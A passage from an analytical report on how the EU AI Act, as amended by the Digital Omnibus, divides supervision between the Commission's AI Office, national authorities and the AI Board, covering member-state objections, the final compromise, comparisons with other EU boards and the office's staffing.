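The request has to go through the country's single point of contact. Most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of these contacts in March 2026, so some authorities may have had no formal way to start the procedure. Article 75a(2) also mentions a request based only on "reason to suspect" a breach, but sets no deadline or required route for it. The Omnibus does not specify how the two kinds of request relate.

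The AI Office must send a copy of each information request to the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. It must also inform that authority before an inspection and pass on reports of serious incidents. Authorities in other countries do not automatically receive these documents, even if many people there use the system.

National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections, if necessary by calling in the police, and the AI Office can ask them to carry out an inspection on its behalf. If a case involves access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

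Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authority responsible for each market concerned. The authority cannot veto or delay the decision. By contrast, when a national authority restricts a system under its own supervision, the Commission and the other national authorities normally have three months to object. If they do, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified, and the national authority must withdraw it if not.

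All these channels are between the AI Office and national authorities and do not involve the Board. Articles 75 to 75d mention the Board only twice. Under Article 75(2), national authorities must inform the Board when they work with the AI Office to evaluate certain general-purpose systems that may break the rules for high-risk uses. Article 75d(2) excludes the Board's internal documents from the file that a company under investigation can see. Neither provision gives the Board a say in whether the AI Office opens a case, accepts commitments, imposes a fine or bans a system.

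## Does the arrangement give the Commission too much power?

Most of the recent dispute about the Commission's power concerns AI systems, because the original Act had already made the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models. Several governments thought the Digital Omnibus went too far in giving the AI Office exclusive competence over certain systems as well. The final law has exceptions for some sensitive uses, but no national authority can take over a case that the AI Office declines. Other critics say the office has too few staff to use its powers.

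### The case for one supervisor

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. It argued that a single supervisor would reduce the risk of conflicting decisions about the same system. Companies would deal with one regulator instead of several, and the AI Office could use what it learned from evaluating a model when examining products built on that model.

The Commission also said that member states were struggling to find specialists. If the AI Office took over supervising the complex systems of model developers and platforms, national authorities could concentrate on the rest. National preparations were slow. By the relevant deadline, 14 of the 27 member states had designated no authority, according to research by Smuha and Yeung cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The Commission's list of national contact points still had only eight entries in March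 2026. However, slow preparation is a temporary problem, and the Omnibus transferred these powers permanently.

The third argument was coherence with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission already supervises very large platforms. The law firm CMS found the rationale clear, since the systems are often complex and operate across borders. Germany also supported central supervision of AI on these platforms, and accepted it for systems from developers of models with systemic risk if the systems were not part of regulated products.

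The proposal is less convincing on why the change had to take this form. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. The proposal also addresses subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. There the Commission notes that only the EU can amend an EU regulation, which is true but doesn't explain why the EU should supervise the systems.

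### What the governments objected to

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, drafted an initial compromise in January 2026 from the member states' feedback, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission's ambitions to simplify AI Act*. It circulated a second draft on 18 February. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains written replies from 21 member states, some of them provisional. France reserved its position on all the articles about the AI Office's new powers.

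Estonia called the draft's compatibility with subsidiarity "legally questionable". The draft would give the AI Office exclusive competence whatever the risk, even over systems with no cross-border effect. Estonia wanted to limit the office to cross-border cases.

Ireland urged the EU to wait until it could judge whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. It proposed that the AI Office act on a platform's AI system only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted on the same breach. Several of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Irish authorities stood to lose considerable power. Still, the Commission had cited its experience with the Digital Services Act as a model but made only general claims about how well it worked.

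Austria's main concern was independence. It argued that an independent national authority must supervise AI in law enforcement, migration, border control and democratic processes, including the courts. A supervisor gets a close look at the data and internal workings of the organisations in these areas, and Austria did not consider the AI Office politically independent. It asked that the office meet the same requirements on independence, impartiality and resources as national authorities. It also wanted enforcement of the bans on certain AI practices to stay at national level.

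The Commission could reply that it has long enforced EU competition law despite being a political body, and that the Court of Justice can review its decisions. This is a good answer for a company that wants to challenge a fine, but less so for someone who suspects that the Commission avoided a case for political reasons, especially as the AI Office must also promote the use of AI.

The Netherlands feared that AI Office staff could inspect the premises of police forces or courts, sometimes without expertise in the field. It wanted the office to supervise only providers. It also asked to preserve national powers over systems for public benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. The Netherlands warned that if the AI Office chose not to act, national authorities could not intervene even when they suspected a breach.

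Some high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, an outside check that they meet the rules, before they can go on sale. Under the draft, the Commission would carry out this assessment and later police the same system. Spain objected that this could undermine the Commission's independence as a supervisor, because the Commission might have to find fault with a system it had approved. Spain asked that the Commission meet the standards that apply to other assessment bodies, but said this was not a red line.

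Sweden worried that requests from the AI Office could strain its own staff. Under the EU's general law on product checks, an authority can refuse a request for help if the work would seriously impair its own tasks, and Sweden wanted the same right here. It also said changes of this kind would normally require a careful impact assessment.

### What the final law contains

| Member state | Request | Law as adopted | Result |
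|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | No such limit | Left out |
| Ireland | Let the home-country authority act first on platform systems | AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers | Left out |
| Austria | Keep banned practices, policing, borders and courts national; apply national independence rules to the AI Office | Exceptions for justice and some police and border systems; no independence rule | Partly met |
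| Netherlands | Limit the AI Office to providers; preserve national powers over sensitive public uses | Office also supervises deployers in the provider's group; same exceptions, but none for public benefits | Partly met |
| Spain | Make the Commission meet the standards for assessment bodies | Commission must give the assessments to designated independent bodies | Partly met |
| Sweden | Allow authorities to refuse burdensome requests | Authorities must provide "necessary assistance" | Left out |
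| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Authorities can make a reasoned request; AI Office answers within four months | Met |
| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public-sector AI | National authority assists the AI Office | Met |

Even where the EU's final text matches a request, the request may not have caused the change, because governments often asked for similar things and Parliament also had to agree to the text.

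The exception for police and border authorities is narrower than Austria and the Netherlands wanted. It covers only systems that these bodies provide themselves, not tools they buy from a model developer. The Dutch warning about an enforcement gap still applies, even though the AI Office must now explain a refusal.

Spain got more than the table suggests. The law changed the draft's "may" to "shall", so the Commission must use independent assessment bodies. Those bodies still act on the Commission's behalf, and it can withdraw the work if they do it badly. Spain also asked for the findings of outside experts and auditors to reach national authorities, and Article 75a(7) now requires this.

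The wording offers Sweden some relief. A national authority "may" carry out an inspection for the AI Office, and the Office can borrow national staff only if their authority agrees. But the general duty to help has no exception for understaffed authorities.

The Board gained a little from these negotiations. Austria and France both asked that the Commission take utmost account of the Board's opinion in its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and the final law includes this. Austria also asked that the Board be able to call for updates to the guidance, but the final law leaves this out.

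Poland and the Netherlands both expected the AI Office's remit to grow, but for opposite reasons. Poland thought most AI supervision could move to the EU level because model development was concentrated in a few companies. The Netherlands thought this would happen because small organisations would soon be able to build their own general-purpose models. Either could be right, because Article 75 applies whenever the same company or group develops both the model and the system. The AI Office's share of the work will depend on how many companies build products on their own models.

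### Parliament and the data protection authorities

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU both accepted central supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same provider, according to an April 2026 analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman. The Council wanted exceptions for law enforcement, border management, financial supervision and the courts. Parliament mostly limited its exceptions to regulated products and critical infrastructure, and it defined related companies more broadly. Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office in 2023, but by 2026 it supported a wider remit for an office inside the Commission than the member states did.

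Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament later passed the law by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final text is closer to the Council's position on the exceptions. Parliament had also wanted an explicit duty for the AI Office to coordinate with data protection authorities, but Articles 75 to 75d contain only a general duty to consult the authorities involved in applying the Act, "where appropriate".

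The legislators also rejected the Commission's proposal to define the AI Office's enforcement powers over systems, including the power to impose fines, through an implementing act. The adopted law sets out those powers itself and leaves only procedural details, such as access to case files, to implementing acts.

On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave its view of the proposal in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The two bodies supported simpler procedures but insisted that these must not weaken fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

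According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned, like the Netherlands, that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office did not. They called for a clear definition of the models that trigger the office's exclusive competence and for close cooperation with data protection authorities. They also asked the legislators to protect the EDPS's role as supervisor of AI in the EU institutions, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. The final law protects that role in its preamble, although Article 75(1) does not list the EDPS among its exceptions.

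The authorities had more success on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under supervision. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they complained that the proposal did not involve data protection authorities in the AI Office's planned EU-level sandbox. The adopted text requires close cooperation with the relevant authorities. The EDPB also wanted observer status at the AI Board, but the Omnibus did not amend the article on the Board's membership, so the EDPB still needs an invitation to attend.

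### How researchers describe the system

*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) examines how EU and national bodies would share the work and how the EU could make enforcement more uniform. Its recommendations include one on the institutional design of the AI Office. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) draws on this work and calls the office a "quasi-agency" because its legal autonomy does not match its autonomy in practice. The office is legally a department of the Commission, but it does much of the work of a separate regulator.

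Some researchers have worried more about too little central control. Marcelin reported in March 2026 that, in their view, the decentralised pattern "remains dominant" in the Act and could lead to uneven enforcement. The Omnibus has since increased central control, but national authorities still supervise most deployers and most high-risk systems that companies build on someone else's model.

Decentralisation can also make the system more robust. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the Act's institutional resilience as adequate, partly because other authorities may be able to compensate if one national authority fails. This safeguard does not apply where the AI Office has exclusive competence.

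### Two other EU boards

The European Data Protection Board has much more power than the AI Board. Under Article 65 of the General Data Protection Regulation, it can issue binding decisions to settle disputes between national authorities. In 2023, it instructed Ireland's data protection authority to fine Meta over transfers of personal data to the United States, and the authority fined the company €1.2 billion. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises on the Digital Services Act, is more like the AI Board, but the Commission chairs it.

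| | AI Board | EDPB | European Board for Digital Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Member-state representative | Member elected by the board | Commission |
| Secretariat | AI Office | EDPS staff, under the chair's instructions | Commission |
| Commission's vote | None | None | None |
| Binding decisions | None | On disputes between national authorities | None |
| Enforcement against the largest companies | Commission for models and certain systems | National authorities | Mainly the Commission |

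The AI Board has more formal independence from the Commission than the digital services board. The EDPB is a board of national authorities with real power, but that power is over its own members. With similar powers, the AI Board could resolve conflicts between national market surveillance authorities, but it still could not stop the AI Office from opening or closing a case.

The Digital Services Act offers a better answer to the Dutch concern. Under it, the Commission alone enforces the special duties of very large platforms. For their other duties, the authority in the company's home country can act as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings on the same breach. The AI Act has no such fallback for the systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. Adding one would keep supervision central in the cases the office takes on and let a national authority pursue those it declines.

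### Is the AI Office too weak?

A few days before the AI Office's powers over models took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 providers that received information requests in August, and some providers have several models.

Experts had anticipated the problem. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which surveyed specialists in several rounds, 84 percent gave one of the two highest ratings to sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities. The percentages and total score correspond to only 18 answers, so this is the view of a small panel.

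The new responsibility for systems adds to the workload. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that these tasks, including the EU-level sandbox, would require 53 full-time staff. It planned to move 15 from other work and find 38 more. It budgeted about €9.9 million for 2026 and 2027, mostly from money already in the Digital Europe Programme. A footnote provisionally listed 48 of the posts as contract agents and seconded national experts.

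The Omnibus added Article 64(3), under which the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. The clause sets no number of posts or budget and applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still depends on the EU's annual budget negotiations. The preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but the Commission plans to rely on contract agents. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but fines go into the EU's general budget.

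Critics such as Benifei and the three civil society groups also want the office to act faster. By late November, it had apparently carried out no evaluations and imposed no fines. This does not show that the office lacks staff, because its enforcement powers were less than four months old and a careful investigation takes time.

The AI Office can have too much legal power and still have too few staff to use it. A staff shortage matters more when a supervisor has exclusive competence, because no other authority can take the cases it has no time for. More staff would reduce this problem but would not make the office more independent of the Commission.

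Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. It must report to Parliament and the Council on whether the office has sufficient powers and whether it needs more resources. The Commission will be evaluating its own department, although the Board can give an opinion. The Commission will also have little evidence on high-risk systems, since the main duties for uses such as recruitment will have applied for only eight months.

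In a broader review due by 2 August 2029, the Commission must assess how enforcement is structured and whether the EU needs a separate agency. That assessment could revive Parliament's 2023 idea of an AI Office outside the Commission.
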